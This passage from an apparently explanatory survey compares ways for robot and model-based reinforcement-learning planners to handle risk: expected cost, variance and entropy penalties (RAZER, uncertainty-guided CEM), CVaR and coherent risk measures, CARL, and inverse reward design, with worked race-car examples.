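Chowdhury and colleagues say that CoLaP needs no extra risk parameter, but the number of steps counted for a failure acts as one. In the ice example, that number is the length of the episode. If the episode ended at step 25 instead of 50, crossing would take 17.5 steps on average and the planner would choose the ice. With the original length and a 10% chance of falling, crossing would take 14 steps on average, so the planner would risk permanent failure to save 6 steps. That choice is correct if only time matters, but the experiments measure success, and the detour is always better on that measure. In the actual system, the cap of 50 chunks applies to every task, although episodes on the ice task last at most 10.

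Kolobov and colleagues studied this choice for problems with dead ends, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached. They give the example of someone who must fly to a concert and can take either a cheap connection that may arrive too late or an expensive private jet. Someone who misses the concert loses the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight can be the rational choice. As the penalty for failure rises, the best policy shifts towards minimising the chance of failure first and the cost second.

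But the penalty for death can't be infinite. Every route up Everest carries some risk of death, so an infinite penalty would make every route's expected cost infinite, and the planner couldn't rank them.

A supporter of expected cost can reply that a penalty for failure at least has a meaning outside the algorithm, since a designer can ask people what risk they would accept. Designers rarely seem to do this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and were able to test nine in detail. Seven gave a better score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

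They also calculated the crash rate at which each of the nine reward functions would score driving and staying parked equally. Even the most cautious one would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

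These costs are not utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so the theorem gives no reason to minimise their expected value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its criticisms beyond systems that learn from rewards to the objective functions of conventional driving software. Supporters of expected cost can fairly say that the remedy is a better cost. Knox and colleagues recommend this. They acknowledge the worry that a large collision penalty could teach a car never to move, and suggest raising the penalty gradually during training.

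Giving a rare disaster a realistic cost makes the expected cost harder to estimate by sampling. Suppose that finishing a trip costs 0 and staying parked costs 10, and that people consider driving and staying parked equally good when the trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. A crash must then cost 1,000,000, and a planner would need about 10 million particles to estimate the expected cost with a standard error of 1. CoLaP avoids this difficulty because its hazards are common.

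### When there is only one run

People often defend averages by appealing to the long run. Over 1,000 independent corners, plan B has a lower total cost than plan A about 64% of the time, and over 100,000 corners it almost certainly does. These figures assume that the car keeps racing after each crash. If the first crash puts it out of racing for good, a car following plan B has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 corners.

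The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the long-run argument: many decisions happen only once or a few times, and repeated trials may not be independent. The second applies to a fleet of cars that use the same dynamics model, because an error in the model can affect every car at once.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern argument doesn't depend on repetition, so neither objection applies to it. It does depend on independence, the most disputed axiom. The standard counterexample is the Allais paradox. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33%, $2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Most also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the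 second pair, so independence requires the same choice in each. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

Defenders of expected utility can call the common pattern a mistake or argue that the outcomes need a fuller description. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, and may be worse than ending up with nothing after losing a gamble that was unlikely to pay off. But if any preference can be made to fit the theory by redescribing the outcomes, the theory no longer rules anything out. For a planner, the fuller description would mean assigning a higher cost to a crash that a safe alternative could have prevented than to one that no plan could have avoided. A cost that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect that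 difference unless the state records which alternatives the planner turned down.

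## Penalising the variance or entropy of predictions

To price a crash correctly, a designer has to know how bad it is, and the planner has to predict how likely it is. Some planners try to get around both problems by charging a plan for being unpredictable, whatever its outcomes are. The general form is

score = mean cost + w × spread

where a larger weight w makes the planner more cautious. If the spread is the standard deviation of the cost, plan B on the race car scores 9.84 + 12.88w, while plan A scores 10 for every w. Any w above about 0.012 is enough for the planner to choose A.

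The designer still has to decide which quantity's spread to penalise (the cost, the state or an estimate of long-term reward), how to measure that spread, and which kind of uncertainty to count.

One argument for the penalty is that a robot is hard to control in places where outcomes are unpredictable. Arruda, Mathew and colleagues (2017) argue in *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* that actions in such places can lead to states from which the robot can't recover.

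Vlastelica and colleagues make another argument, that a network's predicted variance can reveal a hazard even when no particle fails. Suppose a network has learned from many runs of plan B, 2% of which end at the barrier, 3 metres from the car's line. The best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.42 metres. The barrier is seven standard deviations from the mean, so practically no particle drawn from it will reach the barrier, and the estimated expected cost stays near 8. But the network still outputs the standard deviation of 0.42 metres, and penalising it can make B rank below A.

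### The four cost terms of RAZER

Vlastelica and colleagues named their planner RAZER, for risk-averse zero-order trajectory optimisation. "Zero-order" means that the search uses the costs of sampled plans but not their gradients. RAZER searches with an improved version of CEM and predicts with a PETS-style ensemble. For a state s and an action a, network k outputs the mean μₖ(s, a) and the variance σₖ²(s, a) of the next state. The score of an action sequence is a sum of four terms:

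J = J_mean + J_noise + J_explore + J_safe

J_mean is the expected cost as in PETS, averaged over P particles. The next term penalises aleatoric uncertainty:

J_noise = w_A Σₜ √[(1/P) Σₚ σ²(sₜᵖ, aₜ)]

where σ²(sₜᵖ, aₜ) is the variance predicted by whichever network is moving particle p at step t. Because RAZER reassigns particles to networks at every step, as in TS1, it takes the aleatoric part directly from the networks' outputs.

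For the epistemic part, each network also predicts a path without noise, by feeding its own mean prediction back in as the next state. Writing s̄ₜ for the state on this path, the term is

J_explore = −w_E Σₜ √(Varₖ[μₖ(s̄ₜ, aₜ)] + Varₖ[σₖ²(s̄ₜ, aₜ)])

where Varₖ is the variance across the networks. The minus sign makes this a bonus, which sends the agent to collect data where the networks disagree. With enough data the disagreement approaches zero even in noisy places, so the agent has no reason to keep returning to them.

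The last term covers a forbidden region, which is a box with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit hᵢ for each state variable i. At every step, RAZER fits an independent Gaussian to each variable, with the particles' mean mᵢ and standard deviation vᵢ. The predicted probability of being in the box is then

pₜ = Πᵢ [Φ((hᵢ − mᵢ)/vᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − mᵢ)/vᵢ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. RAZER adds a large cost w_S for every step at which this probability exceeds a limit δ:

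J_safe = w_S Σₜ 1[pₜ > δ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This term combines both kinds of uncertainty because a collision is equally bad whichever kind caused it.

The Gaussian formula is fast to compute, but it can miss rare outcomes. Even if the particles include plan B's crashes in the right proportion, the fitted Gaussian gives the area around the barrier a probability of less than one in a billion, so no realistic δ would rule the plan out.

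A different weakness of J_noise is that it adds up the noise that enters at each step but doesn't measure how the noise accumulates. Suppose bumps push the car sideways with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at each of ten steps. J_noise is the same on a banked track that halves every deviation from one step to the next as on a flat track where deviations persist, but the car's final position has a standard deviation of about 0.12 metres on the banked track and 0.32 metres on the flat one.

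### RAZER on four simulated tasks

Vlastelica and colleagues designed BridgeMaze to test the two uncertainties separately. A cube has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge is the longest but has walls, the lower one is shorter and has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest, but random gusts of wind can blow the cube off it.

RAZER and PETS used the same learned model, trained on data from the whole maze. Over 50 runs, PETS reached the goal 58% of the time, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER's success rate rose to as high as 96% as the weight on the aleatoric penalty increased. At still higher weights, the cube moved so slowly that its reward fell.

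The large improvement has more than one possible explanation. Falling into the lava adds a cost of 1 per time step, and Vlastelica and colleagues didn't compare RAZER with a version of PETS that used more particles or a higher cost for falling. Someone who favours minimising expected cost could therefore attribute the 58% to poor sampling or to too low a cost for falling.

The data for that shared model came from a run with the exploration bonus. When PETS gathered its own data, it found the lower bridge and then stopped exploring, while RAZER visited more of the maze as the bonus increased.

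In the noisy pick-and-place task, a robot arm has to move a box to the other side of a table. Random noise loosens the gripper everywhere except near the target. With the penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only in the noise-free area. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 of 100 runs, even with considerable noise. The planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks, so the result shows what the penalty can do when the predicted noise is correct.

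The half-cheetah task used a model learned from scratch. Vlastelica and colleagues added noise whenever the robot ran faster than a set speed. Without the penalty, the robot accelerated into the noisy range, lost stability and ended up slower than it was with the penalty.

They also used the half-cheetah to test the safety term, by adding a virtual ceiling that the body must not cross. RAZER rarely crossed it, while PETS often did. Both planners used the same penalty for a violation but applied it differently. If the penalty is 100 and the predicted probability of a violation is 5%, PETS adds 5 to the expected cost, while RAZER with δ = 1% adds the full 100. Some of RAZER's advantage may therefore come from a larger effective penalty.

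The fourth task uses a simulation of Solo8, a four-legged robot that has to stand up and lean towards a target without touching a fragile object. The robot's actions are noisy, and the planner again used the true simulator. Unlike PETS, RAZER almost always avoided the object, but it tracked the target slightly less accurately. Vlastelica and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the conflict between the two goals and to the fixed number of plans the search could try.

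In the three tasks that test the aleatoric penalty, the noise occurs where it does harm: on a narrow bridge, in a gripper holding a box, and at speeds where the robot loses its balance. None of the tasks has strong noise in a harmless place, where the penalty would make the planner take a needless detour.

### Penalties on unfamiliar states

RAZER rewards epistemic uncertainty, but other planners penalise it. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, define unsafe states as those that the model knows little about. Their planner, uncertainty-guided CEM, adds β × ω to the cost of each action sequence, where

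ω = average over steps t and state variables i of (σᵢₜ² / σ̄ᵢₜ²)

Here σᵢₜ² is the variance of variable i across the particles after t steps, and σ̄ᵢₜ² is the average of that variance in earlier rollouts. The division removes the units and stops the later steps, where predictions always spread out more, from dominating the penalty. Each particle stays with one network for the whole rollout, but the variance still includes some aleatoric uncertainty because the planner doesn't first average over each network's particles.

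Radic Webster and Flach tested this penalty on balancing a pole on a cart. They collected random data and deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. Then they trained the model and kept it fixed. With the penalty, the pole spent less time at the deleted angles, and results varied less across three random seeds, but the planner earned less reward.

The experiment measures time spent in unfamiliar states, not failures. A pole on a cart behaves the same way whether it leans left or right, so the deleted angles are no more dangerous than their mirror images. The penalty steered the agent away from states that were unfamiliar but not especially dangerous, and lowered its reward.

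Arruda and colleagues penalise both kinds of uncertainty together. Their robot pushes a box across a table towards a goal, and MPPI plans the pushes with the step cost

γσ̂ + (x − g)ᵀQ(x − g) + aᵀRa

where x is the position and orientation of the box, g is the goal, and a is the push. The matrices Q and R weight the distance to the goal and the effort. The spread σ̂ comes from an ensemble of ten networks:

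σ̂² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̂²

where M is the number of networks and μ̂ is the average of their means.

In simulation, the box went straight to the goal without the penalty and went around the uncertain region with it. Arruda and colleagues had to balance γ against Q by hand, setting γ to 115 for the first 150 pushes and to zero after that. They also tried a two-stage method that first finds a path with low uncertainty and then uses MPPI to follow it without a penalty. They report that separating the two objectives improved performance significantly.

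They did not test the penalty on hardware. A real Baxter robot pushed the box close to its goal in 8 to 13 pushes, but with γ set to zero. The uncertainty-averse paths needed a larger workspace, and the arm couldn't reach some of the planned pushes.

Arruda and colleagues' planner rolls out only the average prediction, so its goal cost ignores the spread. A small penalty on the spread would not make such a planner risk-averse, because it only adds back the part of the expected cost that the average prediction leaves out. The goal cost gives squared distance a weight of 0.5, so a standard deviation of 0.1 in one coordinate should add 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005, to the expected cost. The planner's penalty adds 115 × 0.1, or 11.5, so nearly all of it is extra caution.

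### Variance penalties in recent planners

A penalty on predicted variance helps only if that variance is accurate. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) simulated a robot on floors with slippery patches. Its dynamics model, tuned for normal floors, gave a region that should have contained the robot's next state 90% of the time, but on slippery floors did so only 6.4% of the time. A penalty based on this model would have treated the slippery patches as no riskier than the rest of the floor.

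Marques and Berenson corrected the variance with data from similar-looking environments, using a separate correction factor for each combination of speed, action and type of floor ahead. This raised coverage on slippery floors to between 91% and 94%. They then planned with MPPI, using a cost that combined the distance to the goal, the total predicted variance and a large penalty if the 90% region touched an obstacle. The robot slowed down on slippery floors and reached all its goals without a collision in 30 runs on each of four maps. With the uncorrected variance, it often crashed.

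A single correction factor for all floors also failed, because it made the regions on normal floors 40 to 53 times too large, so every candidate plan appeared to collide. Every version of the planner used the same cost function, so these experiments show that accurate variances help but don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the obstacle charge.

Some models can't predict where the variance will be high. Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *K-PWM*, added a variance penalty to MPPI for a model whose internal state z changes according to

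zₜ₊₁ = A(aₜ)zₜ + b(aₜ) + noise

The covariance Σ of the internal state then follows

Σₜ₊₁ = A(aₜ)ΣₜA(aₜ)ᵀ + Σ_noise

Neither A nor the noise covariance depends on z. The predicted covariance of the internal state therefore depends only on the initial uncertainty and the actions, and doesn't change if the plan passes through a noisier place. Rajkumar and colleagues report accurate tracking on four simulated robots, but they compared different models under the same planner and did not test the penalty on its own.

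*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) penalises the spread of predicted value instead of the spread of the state. Value is the total reward that an agent expects from a state onwards. The planner multiplies the mean of several value estimates by their standard deviation, and subtracts 0.01 times the product from the reward at each step. Multiplying by the mean lets the same weight work for tasks with different reward scales, but the penalty would become a bonus if the predicted values were negative.

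The penalty had little effect on a trained agent. Removing it reduced the average score from 596 to 583 on one task, from 531 to 524 on another and from 4,348 to 4,239 on a third. All three differences are well within the variation between runs. On a button-pressing task, success rose from 67% to 100% without the penalty. Adding the penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planner, lowered its performance in all three groups of tasks. Spieler and Behnke found the penalty more useful if they also planned with their method during training, when value estimates are less accurate.

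Their penalty measures disagreement among the value networks about a plan's expected cost, so it protects against mistaken estimates but not against known risks. If every network agreed that plan B had an expected cost of 9.84, the penalty would be zero, despite the 2% chance of a crash.

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) plans in order to act, and also replans from stored states to produce training examples for its policy. It applies a similar penalty to uncertain estimates, but only when replanning. When the system acts on an overoptimistic plan, it collects data that can correct the error. It never executes the plans made from stored states, so errors in them can persist.

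The clearest benefit of penalising epistemic uncertainty is that it discourages plans that exploit model errors. Zidan and colleagues describe MOPO, a method that trains a policy on imagined rollouts and subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that when this method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, a stronger penalty lowered both the uncertainty and the imagined reward, and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance.

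A planner can also use a cut-off instead of a weighted penalty. The planner in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a threshold. On a simulated reaching task, planning without this cut-off gave worse results than the policy it was supposed to improve.

### Units, entropy and the choice of state or cost

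A penalty on the variance of the state depends on the units of measurement. Suppose one plan leaves the car's position uncertain by 0.2 metres and its heading by 0.1 radians, while another leaves them uncertain by 0.1 metres and 0.3 radians. The summed variances are 0.05 and 0.10, so the first plan looks safer. If position is measured in centimetres instead, the sums are about 400 and 100, and the second plan looks safer.

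Learned features have no natural units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial text, gives sample code that averages the ensemble's variance over such features and applies a default weight of 1. Multiplying every feature by 10 would multiply this penalty by 100, even if the predictions contained the same information. Dividing by a typical variance, as Radic Webster and Flach do, solves the problem of units but gives every variable the same importance, including those that don't affect the cost.

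Entropy avoids the problem in another way. For a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, it is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

Changing the units adds the same constant to every plan's entropy, so the plans keep the same ranking. Vlastelica and colleagues treat entropy and variance as interchangeable, although they found that RAZER was much more cautious with variance than with entropy.

The two penalties can also rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 at its two steps, and another has 0.2 at both. The first plan has the higher total standard deviation, 1.01 against 0.4. But total entropy depends on the product of the standard deviations, which is 0.01 for the first plan and 0.04 for the second. The first plan therefore gets the smaller entropy penalty, because its very precise step offsets its very uncertain one.

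Measuring the spread of the cost rather than the state would avoid adding metres to radians. Vlastelica and colleagues considered this but chose to measure spread in the state. They concede that the aleatoric penalty is "perhaps the most questionable case" for doing so, but argue that noisy states are usually hard to control and that a measure based on cost becomes invalid when the task changes.

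The second reason is weak for a planner that simulates particles, because it has to compute new costs for a new task anyway. The stronger reason to penalise the variance of the state is that the networks predict it directly, so the penalty doesn't depend on sampling a rare crash.

### When less spread means a worse plan

Even a perfect estimate of the cost's standard deviation can lead to a clearly bad choice. Suppose one plan always costs 10, and another has an even chance of costing 0 or 10. The second is never worse and is better half the time. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is also 5, so with a weight of 2 its score is

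5 + 2 × 5 = 15

and the planner chooses the certain cost of 10. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that a plan which never costs more than another must not get a worse score. The agent in Bowling and colleagues' example, which added an unnecessary cost after a lucky start, shows the same fault.

Reducing the weight doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one plan always costs c, and another costs the same except that it saves an amount s with probability p. The second plan's score is

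c − ps + ws√(p(1 − p))

This is higher than c, and therefore worse, whenever p is less than w²/(1 + w²), regardless of the size of the saving. With w = 2, the planner rejects a chance of a saving with no downside if the probability is below 80%. With w = 0.1, the threshold is about 1%.

If the penalty uses variance instead of standard deviation, the planner rejects a chance p of saving s when ws(1 − p) is greater than 1, so it accepts small savings and rejects large ones. With w = 0.1, it rejects a 50% chance of saving more than 20.

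The rule is safe if all the costs are Gaussian. In that case, the mean plus two standard deviations is the cost that a plan exceeds 2.3% of the time, and ranking plans by this number satisfies monotonicity. Costs may be close to Gaussian when they result from many small, independent errors, such as slight variations in steering over a lap.

The costs of plans with rare disasters are not Gaussian. Suppose one plan costs 100 with probability 0.98 and 200 with probability 0.02, and another costs 104 with probability 0.98 and 4 with probability 0.02. Both have a mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 14, so the planner scores them equally whatever the weight on the variance penalty, even though only the first risks a disaster.

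## Scoring plans by their worst outcomes

Variance penalizes a 2% chance of a very low cost as much as a 2% chance of a very high one. A planner can distinguish the two by scoring each plan only on its highest-cost outcomes. The last two plans have the same mean and standard deviation, but over the worst 5% of outcomes, the plan that sometimes costs 200 averages 140, and the plan that sometimes costs 4 averages 104.

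### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The two usual measures of the expensive end both need a tail fraction α, which the designer chooses. Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that a plan exceeds with probability α or less:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

where Z is the plan's random cost. At α = 0.05, plan B on the race car has a VaR of 8, because only 2% of its outcomes cost more than that. Plan A has a VaR of 10, so a planner that minimises VaR picks B, and would still pick it if a crash cost a million.

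Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α, does depend on how bad the crash is. The worst 5% of plan B's outcomes consists of the crashes, with a probability of 0.02, and enough ordinary runs to make up the other 0.03:

(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 8) / 0.05 = 44.8

At α = 0.5, the same calculation gives plan B a CVaR of 11.68. Plan A's CVaR is 10 at every α. For any α of at least 0.02, plan B's CVaR is 8 + 1.84/α, so the planner chooses A whenever α is below 0.92.

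With α = 1, CVaR is the average cost, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible cost. In *Risk-Averse Ensemble Control for Control-Affine Systems*, Scagliotti and Surowiec (2026) vary α to move between good average performance and a guarantee for every case, in problems where one control signal must steer many slightly different systems.

A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. This works for continuous distributions but not for plan B. Every outcome of plan B costs at least 8, which is its VaR, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 9.84, which is too low. Averaging only the costs above 8 gives 100, which is too high.

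Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over v of { v + (1/α) E[max(Z − v, 0)] }

For plan B at α = 0.05, v = 50 gives 70, v = 100 gives 100, and v = 8 gives the minimum, 44.8. The tutorial *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) points out that setting v to the VaR always gives the minimum. A planner can search for v and the plan together, so it doesn't have to find the VaR first. The quantity inside the braces also contains an ordinary expectation, which particles can estimate.

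With P particles, the planner sorts them by cost and averages the costs of the worst αP. If αP isn't a whole number, the planner can round up or give the last particle a fractional weight. With eight particles and α = 0.3, αP is 2.4, so the planner either averages the worst three equally or gives the third a weight of 0.4.

### The case for coherent risk measures

CVaR is one of many risk measures, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, asked which are sensible for robots. They consider the average not cautious enough for safety-critical work, and warn that adjusting the cost function until minimizing its average produces good behavior can become "cost function hacking". Planning for the worst case is too cautious, since a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive.

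To choose among the measures in between, they imagine an agency that certifies robots. Costs are in money, and before the owner can run the robot, the agency demands a deposit large enough to cover what might go wrong. The risk measure sets the deposit. A "coherent" measure satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: a robot that never costs more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger a deposit.
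- Translation invariance: a certain extra charge of 5 raises the deposit by exactly 5.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so changing the currency makes no difference.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

Majumdar and Pavone add two more requirements. If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks, because combining them provides no diversification. Two robots with the same cost distribution must also be assigned the same risk value. CVaR satisfies all six requirements, and every measure that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different values of α.

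Scoring by mean plus variance breaks monotonicity, as the standard-deviation penalty did when it rejected a free chance of a saving. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives this as the reason variance isn't coherent. Majumdar and Pavone also say that mean-variance scoring breaks translation invariance, but this is a mistake, because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

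VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two cars independently follow plan B, and the agency uses VaR with α = 0.03. Each car alone needs a deposit of 8, so subadditivity would require a joint deposit of at most 16. But the chance that at least one car crashes is 3.96%, which exceeds α and raises the joint deposit to 108. With CVaR, the separate deposits are 69.3 each, and the joint deposit is 109.2, which is less than their sum. Banking regulators replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

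Every coherent measure is also an expected cost under the worst distribution in some set. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its probability under the model. At α = 0.05, the worst distribution raises plan B's crash probability from 0.02 to 0.4, and the expected cost is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 8 = 44.8, as before. A designer who doubts the model's probabilities can treat 1/α as the largest factor by which the model might underestimate any of them.

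Expected cost satisfies all six axioms, so they are a weaker argument against it than they may seem. They rule out VaR and variance penalties but don't determine how cautious a designer should be. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do the two tasks separately, so there are no separate deposits to compare.

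CVaR also violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose the race car's engine has a 5% chance of failing before the corner, with a cost of 1,000 under either plan. With α = 0.05, both plans now score exactly 1,000, so CVaR no longer favours avoiding the crash in the corner. Mixing some of the mean into the score would break the tie, but in favour of plan B.

A related weakness is that CVaR does not count improvements outside the tail. A planner with α = 0.5 is indifferent between a certain cost of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 10, even though the second option might lower the cost and cannot raise it. A large variance penalty is worse, because it makes the planner prefer the certain 10.

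### CARL: planning for the worse half of the particles

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a planner for robots that practise where failure is harmless before moving to an environment where it can do harm. CARL builds on PETS. During pretraining, a property of the environment that the robot can't observe, such as the width of a car, changes from episode to episode. The spread of the particles then reflects uncertainty about which environment the robot is in. In the new environment, CARL plans cautiously and keeps training its model on what happens.

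Its first version changes only the PETS score. It adds up the predicted costs of the worse half of the N particles and divides by N, whereas PETS averages the cost over all N. The new score is half the CVaR at α = 0.5, so it ranks plans in the same order as CVaR.

The second version keeps the average cost and adds a penalty for catastrophes, which people have to label during pretraining. Each network in the ensemble predicts the probability of a catastrophe at every step of the plan. Whenever a network's prediction exceeds 0.5, the planner adds 10,000 to the cost.

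Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a planner that had the same pretraining and kept learning in the same way but ranked plans by expected reward. They reported the best reward reached during adaptation, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task | Pretraining | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Both versions of CARL passed a reward of 70, and the other planner barely improved |
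| Running with a disabled joint (half-cheetah) | A random joint disabled | A joint not disabled before | About 1,400 with the catastrophe penalty, nearly 1,200 with expected reward, 750 with the worse half |
| Turning a corner in a simulated car | Car widths from 0.05 to 0.1 | Width 0.2 | Only the catastrophe penalty got the car around the corner |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes from 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | The catastrophe penalty did best, and the worse half did about as well as expected reward |

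Across all six ball sizes, the hand dropped the balls less often with the catastrophe penalty than with expected reward. On unfamiliar sizes, scoring plans by the worse half of their outcomes led to more drops than both other methods. On the pole task, almost every method failed in nearly every episode once the pole was 1.5 or longer, so CARL's higher reward there came from failing later.

These results are stronger evidence for labelling catastrophes than for CVaR. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the half-cheetah results that caution about reward alone doesn't reliably keep the robot's head off the ground. Someone who prefers expected cost could say that the original reward penalised that failure too lightly and that the second version increased the penalty.

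However, the threshold of 0.5 makes the second version different from an ordinary expected cost. If all five networks correctly give plan B a 2% chance of a crash, none passes the threshold and the penalty is zero. The penalty works when some networks predict a catastrophe and others don't, as happens in unfamiliar environments. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made the car do much worse, because it often didn't turn and sometimes hit a different edge of the road.

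### Uncertainty about the cost function

A planner may predict the outcomes correctly and still be unsure what they should cost. Suppose the cost of a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses, and w holds the cost of each feature. If w is uncertain, the expected cost is

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

so averaging over the possible weights is the same as planning with the mean weights. A robot that is certain a new surface costs 2 per cell and a robot that gives equal odds to −50 and 54 will choose the same route. All the work of representing the uncertainty makes no difference to the plan.

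Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore combined uncertain weights with a cautious planner. In their example, a designer writes a cost function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and doesn't think of lava. They treat the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones. A designer is more likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

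P(designer's weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(−β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows the designer's weights in training, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights. Training contains no lava, so the designer's choice provides no information about the true weight on lava, and the distribution over that weight stays as wide as it was at the start.

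Computing this distribution exactly would require solving a planning problem for every cost function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it either by randomly sampling such functions or by treating the robot's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it.

The planner draws a set of possible weights w₁, w₂, … and minimises

Σₜ maxᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

which charges each step at the highest cost that any sampled weights give it. They also tried choosing one worst set of weights for the whole trajectory, which is less conservative, but the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. They suggest that this is because it needs only one sample to make lava expensive, whereas the other version needs a single sample that gets the worst case right for every type of terrain at once.

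A worst-case planner also needs a reference point against which to measure each plan's cost. Adding the same amount to every plan's feature counts can change which plan has the lowest worst-case cost, although it doesn't change which has the lowest expected cost. If the designer defines the features so that one action's counts are all zero, that action costs zero under any weights. The planner then chooses it unless an alternative costs less than zero under every sampled set of weights. Using the average feature counts from training as the reference point worked best in tests.

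One experiment measured how often a cautious robot entered lava. The training grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grid included 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava that a robot following the designer's weights literally would cross. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to a second, and the cautious robot headed for the cell that both sensors identified as the target.

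The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The planner avoids whatever is unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and expect the robot to have to ask the designer about such cases. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) had the robot put such questions to a simulated designer and compared four ways of being cautious in the meantime. Subtracting the variance of the possible rewards with a weight of 1 balanced reward and certainty better than using a weight of 100 or taking the worst of 10 or 100 samples. While the robot was unsure of the reward, it often took very safe routes that earned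 little, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". This problem disappeared once the robot had learned the reward.

Another drawback of scoring a plan by its worst sampled outcome is that the planner becomes more cautious as it draws more samples. If costs are normally distributed, the worst of 10 samples lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of 100 about 2.5. CVaR, taken as the average of the worst 10%, settles at about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean as the sample grows.

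### Can a planner estimate the tail in time?

A planner has the fewest samples of the worst outcomes, so its estimate of CVaR can be far off. With 20 particles, the worst 5% is one particle. For plan B, that particle is a crash 33% of the time, which makes the estimate 100. Otherwise the estimate is 8. The true value is 44.8, but the average estimate is 38.6. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the estimator as biased but consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of samples grows.

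But a planner can rank plans without an accurate CVaR. With P particles, the standard error of plan B's CVaR at α = 0.05 is roughly 258/√P, 20 times that of its mean. However, the two plans differ by 34.8 in CVaR and only 0.16 in mean, so the standard error falls to the size of the gap at about 55 particles for CVaR and about 6,500 for the mean. The objection is stronger when the planner has to distinguish between two plans with similar tails.

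CVaR doesn't stop a search from favouring candidates whose sampled outcomes happen to be good. If a search compares plan A with 500 copies of plan B, each scored on its own 20 particles, there is practically no chance that it will choose plan A.

Common random numbers, which CoLaP also uses, reduce this effect by testing every candidate against the same disturbances. In the example, either all 500 copies of plan B crash at least once or none of them does, and a CVaR planner picks A 33% of the time instead of almost never. It picks A 95% of the time with 149 shared particles, but would need about 455 per candidate to do as well with separate particles.

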